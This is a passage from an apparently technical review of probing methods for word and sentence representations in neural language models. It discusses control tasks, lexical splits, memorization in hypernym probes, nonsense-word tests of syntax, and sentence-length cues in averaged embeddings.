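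Control tasks also affect comparisons between layers. Earlier studies had found that part of speech was slightly easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the linear probe reproduced this, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But the probe also scored higher on the random labels from the first layer, with 71.2% against 65.2%, so the first layer's small lead may come from its clearer record of word identity. On an untrained network, the probe scored 96.3% on the real labels and 75.7% on the random ones. The second layer's accuracy on the real labels is only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network's, but the probe relies less on word identity to reach it.

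### What selectivity leaves open

A control task measures what a probe can memorize, but it doesn't show that the probe memorized anything on the real task. An MLP that can learn 92.8% of the random tags might still have used grammatical information to reach 97.3% on the real ones, especially if that information was easier to learn than the tags of thousands of separate words. Hewitt and Liang offer memorization only as an alternative hypothesis about the layers.

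Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is too easy and too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label in every sentence. The ideal model for this task memorizes each word's label and guesses the most common label for any new word. A good score may therefore reveal little about how the probe handles labels that depend on context.

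The method also assumes that the representation can't contain the random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption. It uses a trained prompt, instead of an added classifier, to get the labels out of the language model itself. Other experiments in the paper had suggested that prompting was the least able to learn a task on its own, yet it scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity, it would have looked like the worst probe. The vectors don't contain the random tags, but they do contain word identities, which a very simple probe can use to look the tags up. Low selectivity can therefore be due to a representation that makes word identity easy to extract, as well as to an overly powerful probe.

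In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. A probe for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, had accuracy above 0.9 in most languages and selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 at all depths. A probe for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", had accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers that declined with depth, but its selectivity stayed close to zero throughout.

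Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the high early accuracy on base forms. That is true in a sense, but the control task could hardly have given any other result. A word almost fully determines both its base form and its random label, so the two tasks are nearly the same, and subtracting one score from the other leaves little. Selectivity is informative when the target property could in principle vary for the same word, as part of speech does for "Met". Li and Subramani also mention that there are far more base forms than inflections, which makes the two tasks hard to compare.

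Their comparison of probes agrees with the ELMo results. MLPs recovered base forms more accurately than linear probes did, but with lower selectivity, so part of their gain probably came from memorization. Linear probes were also more selective for inflection on average, but the difference varied much more than it did for base forms.

Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov points out that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) follows 12 properties through the training of two language models and uses selectivity to measure what a probe can read. Some of these properties are statistics about two or three consecutive tokens, so the paper adapts the control task by giving a random label to each pair or triple instead of each word.

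*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position rather than word identity. Its probes predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer, and states from early in the reasoning do so more often. One control therefore gives a random label to each position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves only the positional pattern. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they must use information other than position.

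### Comparing words the probe has and hasn't seen

You can also look for memorization without inventing labels, by testing the probe on words that were not in its training data. For vectors that don't depend on context, this is easy to do with a *lexical split*, in which the training and test sets share no words in the tested positions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of times a character occurs in a word, uses such a split and argues that it makes control tasks irrelevant because there is no stored label to recall.

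Splits are harder to make when the network has to read whole sentences, because any two large sets of sentences share most of their common words. Testing only on the words that happen to be new isn't a fair comparison either, since new words tend to be rare. Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, get around this by making the seen and unseen words alike:

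1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves and train the probe on one half only.
2. Call a word "seen" if it occurs only in the half used for training, and "unseen" if it occurs only in the other half.
3. Score the probe on the test set, separately for seen and unseen words, and ignore all the rest.
4. Repeat with new random halves and average the scores.

Each word falls into a group at random, so the groups should be equally hard. The difference between the two scores estimates the effect of memorization on the real labels.

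They applied this to a Czech–English translation network, with part of speech as the target property. On the network's word embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, a linear probe trained on 50 sentences scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to about 5 points. The gaps were much smaller on the encoder's output, where the vectors depend on context. As the training set grew, the gap fell from 3.3 points to zero for the linear probe and from 4.4 to 1.6 for an MLP.

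Probes that can memorize a lot may therefore memorize little in practice. An MLP on ELMo could learn most of a set of random tags, yet an MLP on the translation network lost only a few points on words it had never seen. The networks and languages differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the general point that large training sets favor learning a rule over memorizing a list. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder showed the opposite pattern and benefited most from more data, but its vectors contained no grammatical rule for a probe to learn.

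The method misses nearly all common words, because a word that occurs in k training sentences lands entirely in one half with a probability of about 2 × (1/2)^k. That probability is 1 for k = 1 and about 1 in 500 for k = 10. Rosa and colleagues accept this for the most frequent words, such as prepositions, which a network may well treat as special cases, but they regard the loss of ordinary nouns and verbs as a shortcoming.

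### Seventeen datasets with the repeated items removed

Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured how much the standard datasets allow a probe to memorize. They examined *edge probing*, a family of tests in which the probe receives the average vector of a word or phrase, or of two phrases, and predicts a label such as "person" or "these two refer to the same thing". Their 17 datasets covered 10 tasks. For each dataset, they calculated how many test items a simple rule could solve without any network:

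- The exact-match rule applies when the test item also occurs in the training data and has only one label there.
- The label-frequency rule guesses a label according to how often each one went with the item in training.

The exact-match rule covered 98.06% of the test items for part of speech in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and 86.87% in a dataset of named entities. It covered only 3.35% in SemEval, where the task is to name the relation between two nouns, because pairs of phrases seldom recur. A probe can still memorize in this task by learning a label from one of the two words. The label-frequency rule was weaker, at 65.40% on the OntoNotes tags and 0.11% on SemEval.

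To test whether probes actually use these rules, Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained linear and MLP probes on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each with pretrained and with random weights. They then removed from the test set the items that a rule could solve and recorded the relative drop in accuracy. The table gives results for the exact-match rule with linear probes on BERT.

| Dataset | Items removed (%) | Drop, pretrained (%) | Drop, untrained (%) | Accuracy left, pretrained | Accuracy left, untrained |
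|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.06 | 15.5 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.87 | 9.2 | 34.5 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62.17 | 9.2 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Whether a dependency exists (Penn Treebank) | 68.04 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Relation between nouns (SemEval) | 3.35 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 55.1 | 22.4 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, the untrained encoders lost more than the pretrained ones, and in 8 of those they lost more than twice as much. The 11 seem to include one dataset, about which phrases refer to the same thing, that showed the pattern only after the researchers balanced its labels. In four of the other six, the researchers say, the filter had removed too few items to make much difference. The last two cover whether a dependency exists between two words.

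Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased data is largely why researchers had reported similar scores for pretrained and untrained encoders. Many had blamed the probes instead. For example, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a new kind of probe that also takes into account how hard the labels are to learn. According to Ray Choudhury and Kalra, an ordinary linear probe is enough to reveal the difference between pretrained and untrained encoders once the memorizable items are removed.

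The evidence mostly supports them. The drops and the remaining accuracies imply that an MLP on the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech tags originally scored about 97% with BERT and 83% with random weights. Filtering widened that gap from 14 points to 35. On SemEval, where there was almost nothing to memorize, BERT led by more than 30 points before any filtering.

But the probe's capacity also matters. In the task of predicting whether a dependency exists in the Penn Treebank, the linear probe showed almost no difference between BERT and random weights after filtering. On the same filtered items, the MLP scored 86.7% with BERT and 80.1% with random weights, so the linear probe was too simple to show all of BERT's advantage. Control tasks on ELMo also gave very different results for linear probes and MLPs, even with the words and vectors held constant. Repeated words give a probe something to memorize,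 and its capacity limits how much it can store.

The size of the drops also calls for some caution. The filtered OntoNotes set has only about 4,100 of the original 212,121 items, and these are unusual words or unusual uses. The exact-match shares also look too high for the stated rule. The rule supposedly covers 97.11% of the Penn Treebank's test tags, but Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored 89.9% on the same corpus, even though it could also guess when a word had several tags. Their smaller vocabulary probably explains only part of the difference. The count may include every item that occurred at least once in training with the correct label. If so, the filter keeps only items that a memorizing probe will get mostly wrong, and its design is partly responsible for a steep fall for the untrained encoders.

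### Sentences made of nonsense words

Removing familiar items still leaves real words, which carry meaning. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "ball", you can guess which words belong together without any grammar, because dogs chase balls. A probe for sentence structure could do the same using the word meanings in the vectors.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where "slithy toves" is recognisably an adjective and a noun although neither word means anything. They took the test sentences of an English corpus and replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with an invented word, matching the original word's ending if it had one. They kept function words such as "the", so both versions had the same grammatical structure.

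They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. The *structural probe* predicts how many steps apart two words are in the sentence's dependency tree. The *perceptron probe* learns the same distances but is trained to get the whole tree right, and its score is the percentage of links it finds. If the probes relied only on grammar, the invented words should not change their scores.

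All the scores fell, with the perceptron probe losing an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used each word and its position but not its context. The structural probe did worse relative to its baselines. Measured by correlation with the true distances, BERT's lead over a method that ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 ended up at 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next one.

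Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning helps, so they may have relied on meaning even if the vectors also contained purely grammatical information. A fair test of the models would train the probes on nonsense too, but the researchers had too few invented words for that. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the language models had never encountered these words and represent them poorly.

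The strong baselines show how well a probe can do without any words. Links between neighbours are common in English, and a probe that learns this will appear to detect some grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses three sets of controlled sentences and finds the same bias in structural probes on newer models. The probes link two words more readily the closer they are, and do poorly on deeply nested structures. The predictability of individual words to the model had no visible effect. Despite these weaknesses, the probes identified grammatical links far better than a linear baseline did.

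Probing studies still do not routinely test on nonsense sentences. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which traces how BERT builds sentence structure across layers, lists semantic cues among its limitations and leaves the Jabberwocky test to future work.

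## Lexical memorization in probes of relations between words

A *hypernym* is a more general term for something, as "animal" is for "dog", and "dog" is a *hyponym* of "animal". To test whether word vectors record this relation, researchers train a probe to decide from the vectors of two words, x and y, whether y is a hypernym of x. The correct label depends on both words, since "animal" is a hypernym of "dog" but not of "screen". However, a probe can often predict the label from one word alone, because most of the pairs that contain "animal" in a typical dataset have the same label.

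### A score with no term for the relation

The simplest way to give a probe two vectors is to join them end to end, which is called *concatenation*. If each vector has 300 entries, a linear probe learns 600 weights. Call the first 300 of them w₁ and the other 300 w₂. The probe's score is then

s(x, y) = w₁ · x + w₂ · y + b

The probe scores x as a possible hyponym and y as a possible hypernym, then adds the two scores. Roller and Erk (2016) point out in *Relations such as Hypernymy* that neither score depends on both words.

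Suppose the training data contains dog–animal and cat–animal, both labelled as hypernym pairs. Training raises the score of "animal" in the second slot, say to 2.0. Let "dog" score 0.5 and "cat" 0.6 in the first slot, with b = −1. The two pairs then score 1.5 and 1.6, which the probe converts to probabilities of 82% and 83%. *Relational Word Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2019) uses the pair screen–animal to illustrate this kind of error. If "screen" scores 0.2 in the first slot, the pair scores 1.2, and the probe gives it a 77% probability of being a hypernym pair.

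More training can't fix this in general. Suppose the probe should also accept screen–device and reject dog–device. Each side of the following equation adds up the same four word scores, plus 2b:

s(dog, animal) + s(screen, device) = s(dog, device) + s(screen, animal)

If the probe accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so the probe accepts at least one of the false pairs. No choice of weights classifies all four pairs correctly, whatever information the vectors contain.

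Many studies use the difference y − x instead. The score becomes w · y − w · x + b, which is the same sum with w₁ = −w₂. Such a probe can compare how category-like the two words are, but it still can't determine whether the relation holds between them.

Multiplying the vectors entry by entry does add an interaction. The score is then Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b, so the contribution of each entry of y depends on x. With equal weights, the sum is proportional to the dot product of the two vectors, which for vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity. This lets a probe detect that "screen" and "animal" have little in common. But the product is the same in either order, so the probe needs something like the product and the difference together to also distinguish dog–animal from animal–dog.

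### Probes that ignore one of the words

The best-known evidence that this matters in practice comes from Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They trained small classifiers on fixed word vectors, which is probing, though they didn't call it that. They built nine sets of vectors from Wikipedia and tried four inputs: the concatenation, the difference, x alone and y alone. Two of their five datasets, BLESS and Baroni 2012, are about hypernyms. The others also count looser relations as positive, such as cause and effect.

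Levy and colleagues first split each dataset at random, so the same words appeared in both training and test pairs. One classifier received only the identity of word y, without its vector, so it could only memorize. Another also received the word vectors. The researchers then made a lexical split, assigning each word to either training or test and dropping every pair with one word from each set.

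The table gives F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true) and recall (the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts).

| Dataset | Pairs (positive) | Random split: identity of y only | Random split: with vectors | Lexical split: best probe | Lexical split: vector of y only | Lexical split: cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 (880) | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
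| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 (1,337) | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 (1,385) | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 (920) | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 (945) | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

On BLESS, using word vectors gave no improvement over memorizing a list of words, and the best score fell from 0.960 to 0.665 under a lexical split, where no test word appears in the training data. Under that split, a probe given only the second word of each pair scored within 5 points of the best probe on four of the five datasets.

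Baroni 2012 is the exception because its builders made the negative pairs by rearranging the words of the positive ones, so every y occurs about equally often with each label. The classifier given only y got an F1 of 0.663, close to the 0.667 that a classifier would get by always answering "yes" on a balanced dataset, which suggests that it had learned nothing useful.

If probes mostly ignore the relation, they should accept mismatched pairs as readily as true ones. Levy and colleagues tested this by recombining all the x and y words from the true test pairs into mismatched pairs such as banana–animal. The share of mismatched pairs a probe accepted was about 0.935 times its recall, so a probe that recognised 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. Nobody checked the recombined pairs by hand, and a few are probably true, but that could hardly account for a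 ratio so close to 1.

Levy and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned whether y is a *prototypical hypernym*, a word that looks like the name of a category, and to a lesser extent whether x looks like an instance. To see how this showed up in the vectors, they trained a probe on vectors whose entries count neighbouring words. Among its highest-weighted entries for y were "other" and "any" just before the word and "such" just after it. These come from phrases like "animals such as cats" and "cats and other animals", which are known as *Hearst patterns* after the researcher who first used them to find hypernyms. But the vector for "animals" records only that "such" often follows the word, not which animals came next.

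They also tried classifiers that take the similarity of x and y into account. The ratio of mismatched acceptances to recall fell from 0.935 to 0.618, but F1 improved only slightly overall and got worse on some datasets. They suspected that vectors built from the contexts of single words may lack the information.

Their claim that classifiers with a polynomial kernel have the same flaw as linear ones is too strong. A quadratic kernel gives the classifier access to every product of an entry of x and an entry of y, so it could in principle learn an interaction. The mismatched-pair results suggest that the polynomial-kernel classifiers they trained mostly didn't.

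### What a lexical split costs

A lexical split discards every pair that has one word in training and the other in test. If you assign each word by a coin flip, you lose about half the pairs, and Levy and colleagues did lose about half of theirs. Setting aside 20% of the words for testing instead would keep 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pairs, but only 4% of the original pairs would be in the test set.

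Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, built a much larger dataset of 70,679 pairs from WordNet (a database of English words and their relations) and three other knowledge bases. The lexical split keeps 28,295 of these pairs and reduces the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335.

They compared the best probe on word vectors with their own system, HypeNET, which reads the grammatical paths that connect x and y in Wikipedia sentences, such as "x is a y". Its integrated version also receives the two word vectors. They also included SLQS, an older formula that compares how general the typical contexts of the two words are.

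| Method | F1, random split | F1, lexical split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.101 |
| HypeNET, integrated | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.201 |
| SLQS | 0.589 | 0.464 | 0.125 |

The probe's drop of 0.109 can't be read as the amount it had memorized, because SLQS fell by more and doesn't train on labelled pairs. Shwartz and colleagues only tuned a threshold and one other setting for it. The pairs that remain after the lexical split are probably harder, or at least different. In samples of 50 wrongly accepted pairs, part–whole pairs such as a town and its country made up 38% of SLQS's errors on the random split and 48% on the lexical split.

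The smaller training set could also account for some of the probe's drop. Cutting the random split down to 20,335 training pairs would test this directly. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) provide some indirect evidence in *Hypernyms under Siege*. Their lexical splits of four datasets discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training, and performance did not fall dramatically. They suggest that the large gaps Levy and colleagues reported may be partly due to small training sets, since that study divided the surviving pairs equally between training and test.

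HypeNET's drop is harder to interpret. Shwartz and colleagues attribute it to over-generalization, not memorization. On the random split, the system learned specific paths such as "X is Y published", which it used when Y was "magazine". On the lexical split, it learned only the general "X is Y", which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem". This explanation is only partly convincing. An overly general rule should mainly hurt precision, but the integrated system lost more recall (0.890 to 0.617) than precision (0.913 to 0.809). Also, learning a path that fits little besides magazines is close to memorizing the word "magazine".

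The same study found a flaw in how Levy and colleagues tuned their classifiers. Researchers usually choose settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights, by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on a separate validation set. Levy and colleagues kept the test words separate but took the validation pairs from the training portion. If the validation pairs contain training words, the setting that allows the most memorization may score best, and the chosen probe then does worse on new words than it could have. Shwartz and colleagues therefore used separate vocabularies for training, validation and testing.

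Roller and Erk use a less wasteful way to split the data. They divide the x words into 20 groups and test on each group in turn, training on all the pairs that share no word with the test pairs. If "car" is in the group, then car–vehicle and car–truck are test pairs, and no training pair may contain "car", "vehicle" or "truck". This tests every pair exactly once, although the size of the training set varies a lot. They adopted this scheme partly because scores differed considerably from one random lexical split to another, so the score from a single split can be misleading.

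*RankAlign* (2025) treats words as points in a network and word pairs as links, then uses an algorithm to divide the network while cutting few links. Its hypernym data still shrank from 3,000 training and 1,000 test pairs to 2,676 and 419.

### New pairs of familiar words

Shwartz and colleagues also question whether a lexical split is the right test for a practical system. Someone extending a knowledge base will usually ask about a new pair in which at least one word is familiar, and it then helps to know how often a word such as "animal" has been a hypernym. They call this a term's "prior probability", and they doubt that pairs of two unfamiliar words are common enough to justify training without it.

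That argument is reasonable for a system that has to produce answers, provided the new pairs resemble the old ones. It doesn't apply to a probe, because the prior probability of "animal" comes from the labels of the training pairs, not from the vectors.

The prior also depends on how the pairs were chosen. BLESS starts from 200 concrete nouns and lists words related to each, so "animal" appears mostly next to the names of animals. According to *Hypernyms under Siege*, the 1,185 hypernym pairs in the test portion of BLESS contain only 129 different hypernyms. If you paired "animal" with random nouns from a dictionary, most of the pairs would be false, so its association with a positive label is an artifact of the selection.

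Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) show in *HyperLex* how this affects individual predictions. They asked people to rate 2,616 word pairs from 0 to 10 for how far x is a type of y, then trained linear regressions to predict the ratings from word vectors. These included ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The table gives some of the predictions from concatenated vectors.

| Pair | People | Ordinary regression | Ridge regression |
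|---|---|---|---|
| mammal–animal | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| plant–animal | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| rib–animal | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| animal–mammal | 1.25 | 6.61 | 4.99 |

People's ratings of the three pairs that end in "animal" differ by almost 10 points, but the ordinary regression's predictions differ by only 0.2. Vulić and colleagues note that this pattern also helps explain why trained models beat cosine similarity on their random split, since many of the test pairs that end in "animal" have high ratings. On the lexical split, almost none of the ordinary regressions beat cosine similarity. That split also had less training data and more verbs in its test set (26.4% compared with 17.3%), so it too differed from the random split in more than word overlap.

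### Regions of the space

Levy and colleagues' probes labeled mismatched pairs as positive on the lexical split too, where the test words did not appear in the training data. Something other than memorized words must have caused these errors.

One explanation, from *Hypernyms under Siege*, is that similar words have similar vectors, so a probe may learn that certain regions of the space contain category words. A lexical split doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the same word from appearing in both the training and test data. For example, "device" is in the BLESS training data and "appliance" is in the test data. Their vectors are close together, so a linear probe that gives one a high score in the second slot will also give the other a high score.

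One of the datasets in that study, Weeds, already limits memorization because each word occurs only once in each slot. Probes did worse on it than on the other datasets but still clearly beat chance, so they must learn something more general than a list of words.

To test whether that included the relation, the researchers took 139 words from BLESS hypernym pairs and gave each one a hypernym belonging to another word, producing pairs such as rifle–animal and salmon–weapon. They added these as negative examples and ranked all the pairs by the probe's score. Average precision over the top 100, which is 1 if they are all true hypernym pairs, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The probe accepted 121 of the 139 switched pairs. The average precision of an untrained formula that directly compares the two words' contexts rose from 0.818 to 0.882.

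This probe had seen many of the words during training, so the experiment can't by itself show whether the probe relied on memorized words or on regions. Levy and colleagues' test used new words, and the two results together suggest that most of the problem remains after a lexical split.

Roller and Erk looked at what defines such a region. They trained a linear probe on concatenated vectors and searched for the words closest to w₂, the weights for the hypernym slot. If the probe had simply memorized its training words, they should have been at the top of the list, but very few were. For BLESS, the list included "lifeform", "equipment" and "herbivore". Their method places words and contexts in the same space, so they could also search for the contexts closest to w₂. For BLESS, the top ones were all of the form "such as submarine" or "such as ship", which are Hearst patterns that the probe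 had learned from labelled pairs alone.

This helps explain why the probe succeeds on new words. Words that often come before "such as" tend to name categories, including words the probe has never seen. The vectors therefore contain information about which words name categories, and a researcher looking for that information could fairly say the probe had found it. But it isn't information about how two particular words are related.

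Adding product features helps somewhat. Camacho-Collados and colleagues trained a regression on the *HyperLex* lexical split and measured the correlation between its predictions and people's ratings. The correlation was 0.299 when the regression used only the difference between the word vectors, and 0.372 when it also used their product and sum. Some of this gain may come from the sum rather than the product, because a model that has both the sum and the difference can weight x and y separately, as it could with the concatenation.

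They also mention an error with the same cause for a different relation. A system that had learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany predicted that Moscow is also the capital of Germany, because the two cities have similar vectors.

### Relation probes on language models

The argument about sums applies to vectors that a network computes for each word separately. If a language model processes both words in one text, the vector of the later word can include information about the earlier one. Even a linear probe could then read the relation, if the model had computed it. But the words and labels in the dataset are unchanged, so the probe can still use the same shortcuts.

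*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Ravichander and others trained a small neural probe to recognise hypernyms from BERT's vectors for two tokens. They concluded that words leaking between the training and test sets can inflate a probe's performance, and that BERT's vectors don't consistently reflect hypernymy.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used a lexical split, so no base form of a word appeared in both training and test pairs. They took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into sentences such as "The word A relates to B". They averaged the model's vectors over all the tokens and trained a probe to pick one of the five labels. With the best layer chosen separately for each label, a probe on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) correctly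 labelled 98% of antonym pairs, 84% of hyponym pairs, 75% of hypernym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs. Guessing would get 20%. For the much smaller GPT-2, the best score on hypernyms was 56%.

These probes can't have memorized the words, but they could still use the regions that words fall in. In a hypernym pair the more general word comes second, and in a hyponym pair it comes first. A probe that recognizes category words and their positions could therefore separate the two without checking whether the words are related. The unrelated pairs would reveal this only if enough of them contained category words, as screen–animal does. The same study also switched parts of the model's activations on and off to see what changed the probe's answer, but that can't settle the question because it measures what the probe uses, not whether the probe is right about the relation.

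Variants of a word can also leak between splits, because language models have separate vocabulary entries for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains probes to recognise WordNet categories of single words from a model's output vectors, one for each vocabulary entry. Its main split assigns entries independently, so variants of one word can end up on both sides. The paper therefore repeats the probe with all variants of each word on the same side of the split.

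*Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) applies the same idea to phrases. It probes for whether a phrase is used idiomatically, and tests only on phrases that were not in the training data. It repeatedly draws 7 of its 28 phrases at random for testing, and the averaged results agree with those from its fixed split.

A split that deals with regions has to separate meanings as well as words. One split in *RankAlign* does this, although it tests a language model trained on the task rather than a separate probe. The researchers held out 10 of the dataset's 44 hypernyms, including "vehicle", "musical instrument" and "kitchen tool", and checked that these had little overlap in meaning with the ones left for training. They could do this by hand because there were so few hypernyms.

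## Sentence length and word content in probes of sentence embeddings

A relation probe receives one vector for each word. Many other probes receive a single vector for a whole sentence, called a *sentence embedding*, and predict a property of the sentence, such as its tense. These probes can use the sentence's length and the words it contains as simple cues in place of the property itself. How easily a probe can detect these cues depends on how the network combines the word vectors into one.

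Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, measured this by making such surface features the target. They took 200,000 Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words and set three tasks:

- Length: put the sentence into one of eight ranges, such as 5 to 8 words.
- Word content: given the sentence vector and a word's vector, decide whether the sentence contains the word.
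- Word order: given the sentence vector and the vectors of two of its words, decide which came first.

The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. The sentence vectors came mainly from a plain average of each sentence's word vectors or from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and is trained to reproduce the sentence from it.

### Why an average reveals the number of words

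Averaging word vectors divides their sum by the number of words, so Adi and colleagues didn't expect the average to encode sentence length at all. But the probe predicted the correct length range for 45% to 65% of sentences, depending on the size of the vectors, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common range. With the autoencoder's vectors, the probe scored 82% to 87% if the vectors were large enough.

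Adi and colleagues tested whether long sentences simply use different words by replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary and running the length task again. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the particular words couldn't be the main source of the length information. They then plotted the norm (vector length) of the averaged vectors against the number of words and found that it shrinks as sentences grow.

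This follows from how averages behave. Treat the n word vectors x₁, …, xₙ as independent draws with mean μ, and let σ² be the expected squared distance of a word vector from μ. The squared norm of their average is the sum of all the dot products xᵢ · xⱼ, divided by n². There are two kinds of terms in that sum:

- For the n terms that pair a word with itself, the expected value is |μ|² + σ².
- For the n(n − 1) terms that pair two different words, the expected value is |μ|².

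Adding them up gives

E|x̄|² = (1/n²) [ n(|μ|² + σ²) + n(n − 1)|μ|² ] = |μ|² + σ²/n

With μ = 0 and σ = 3, the expected squared norm is 9/n, so the root-mean-square norm is 1 for a 9-word sentence and 0.5 for a 36-word sentence. The norm falls because the word vectors point in different directions and partly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the number of words grows. The curve also flattens, with the norm dropping by 0.39 from 5 words to 10 but by only 0.15 from 35 to 70. Adi and colleagues saw the same flattening in their data.

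The norm is a fairly precise measure too. If the 300 entries of a vector were independent and equally variable, the squared norm would typically stray from its expected value by √(2/300), or about 8%. A probe could then estimate the length of a 20-word sentence to within a word or two. Real word vectors are less tidy, so the estimate will be rougher. (The formula covers averages of separate word vectors. Norms inside a language model have other causes.)

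A shared mean makes the effect harder to see. If |μ| is 2 and σ is still 3, the norm falls only from 2.24 to 2.06 between 9 and 36 words. A probe with a hidden layer can still use the cue, because it can in effect subtract μ before computing the norm.

A linear probe can't use distance from μ to detect length, because short sentences lie further from μ than long ones in every direction, and no flat boundary separates an outer shell from the ball inside it. On the length task of Conneau and colleagues, an MLP scored 66.6% on averaged word vectors and logistic regression 54.8%. The linear probe still did far better than the 20% baseline, so the averages must carry length in some other way as well. One possibility is the full stop. If nearly every sentence ends with one, its vector has weight 1/n in the average, which a linear probe can detect directly.

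*Max pooling* reveals length in a different way. It sets each entry of the sentence vector to the largest value that the entry takes at any position, and the largest of n random numbers tends to grow with n. The largest of 9 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.5, and the largest of 36 averages about 2.1. Every entry therefore tends to increase with sentence length, which a linear probe can detect. Both kinds of probe predicted length with 90.3% accuracy from the vectors of a convolutional network with random weights and max pooling, though the network also received an explicit code for each word's position, which must have helped.

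Nearly any probe of sentence embeddings can use sentence length, whether or not the network has learned anything. Suppose a dataset labels sentences by whether they contain a relative clause. Sentences with one will be longer on average, so unless the dataset's builder matches the lengths, a probe can get some of the answers right by telling long sentences from short ones.

### Words that had only one label

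The word-content task needs negative examples, which pair a sentence with a word it doesn't contain. Adi and colleagues found that drawing this word at random, the obvious method, led probes to memorize words as positive or negative and ignore how the word related to the sentence. The same failure occurred in hypernym probes, where the label often depended on only one of the two inputs.

Their remedy was to choose each negative word from those that served as a positive example for some other sentence. This should help a lot with rare words, but it probably leaves a bias for common ones. For example, a word that occurs in 60% of sentences can be a negative example only for the other 40%. If the builder otherwise draws it equally often for both roles, about 1/1.4, or 71%, of its examples will be positive. You can check for this bias by replacing the sentence vectors with random ones and seeing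 whether the probe still beats 50%.

The order task had a similar problem. Averaging word vectors gives the same result for any word order, yet a probe on the averages scored 70%, where guessing scores 50%. Adi and colleagues reran the task without any sentence vector, giving the probe only the two words, and its score fell by about 3 percentage points. Some words usually come before others in English, and the probe had learned which. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, the score from averages fell to chance. A probe on the autoencoder's largest vectors scored 91% on ordinary sentences and still scored well on shuffled ones, so those vectors do record order.

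### Ten tasks and their controls

Conneau and colleagues extended this work to ten tasks. They wanted every task to need only a sentence vector as input, so that the results would be more general and easier to interpret. Their word-content task therefore uses sentences that each contain exactly one of 1,000 medium-frequency words, and the probe predicts which one.

The table gives accuracy on all ten tasks for several baselines and for two versions of a recurrent network with max pooling, one with random weights and one trained to translate English into German.

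| What the probe predicts | Most common label | Length alone | Word counts | Averaged vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
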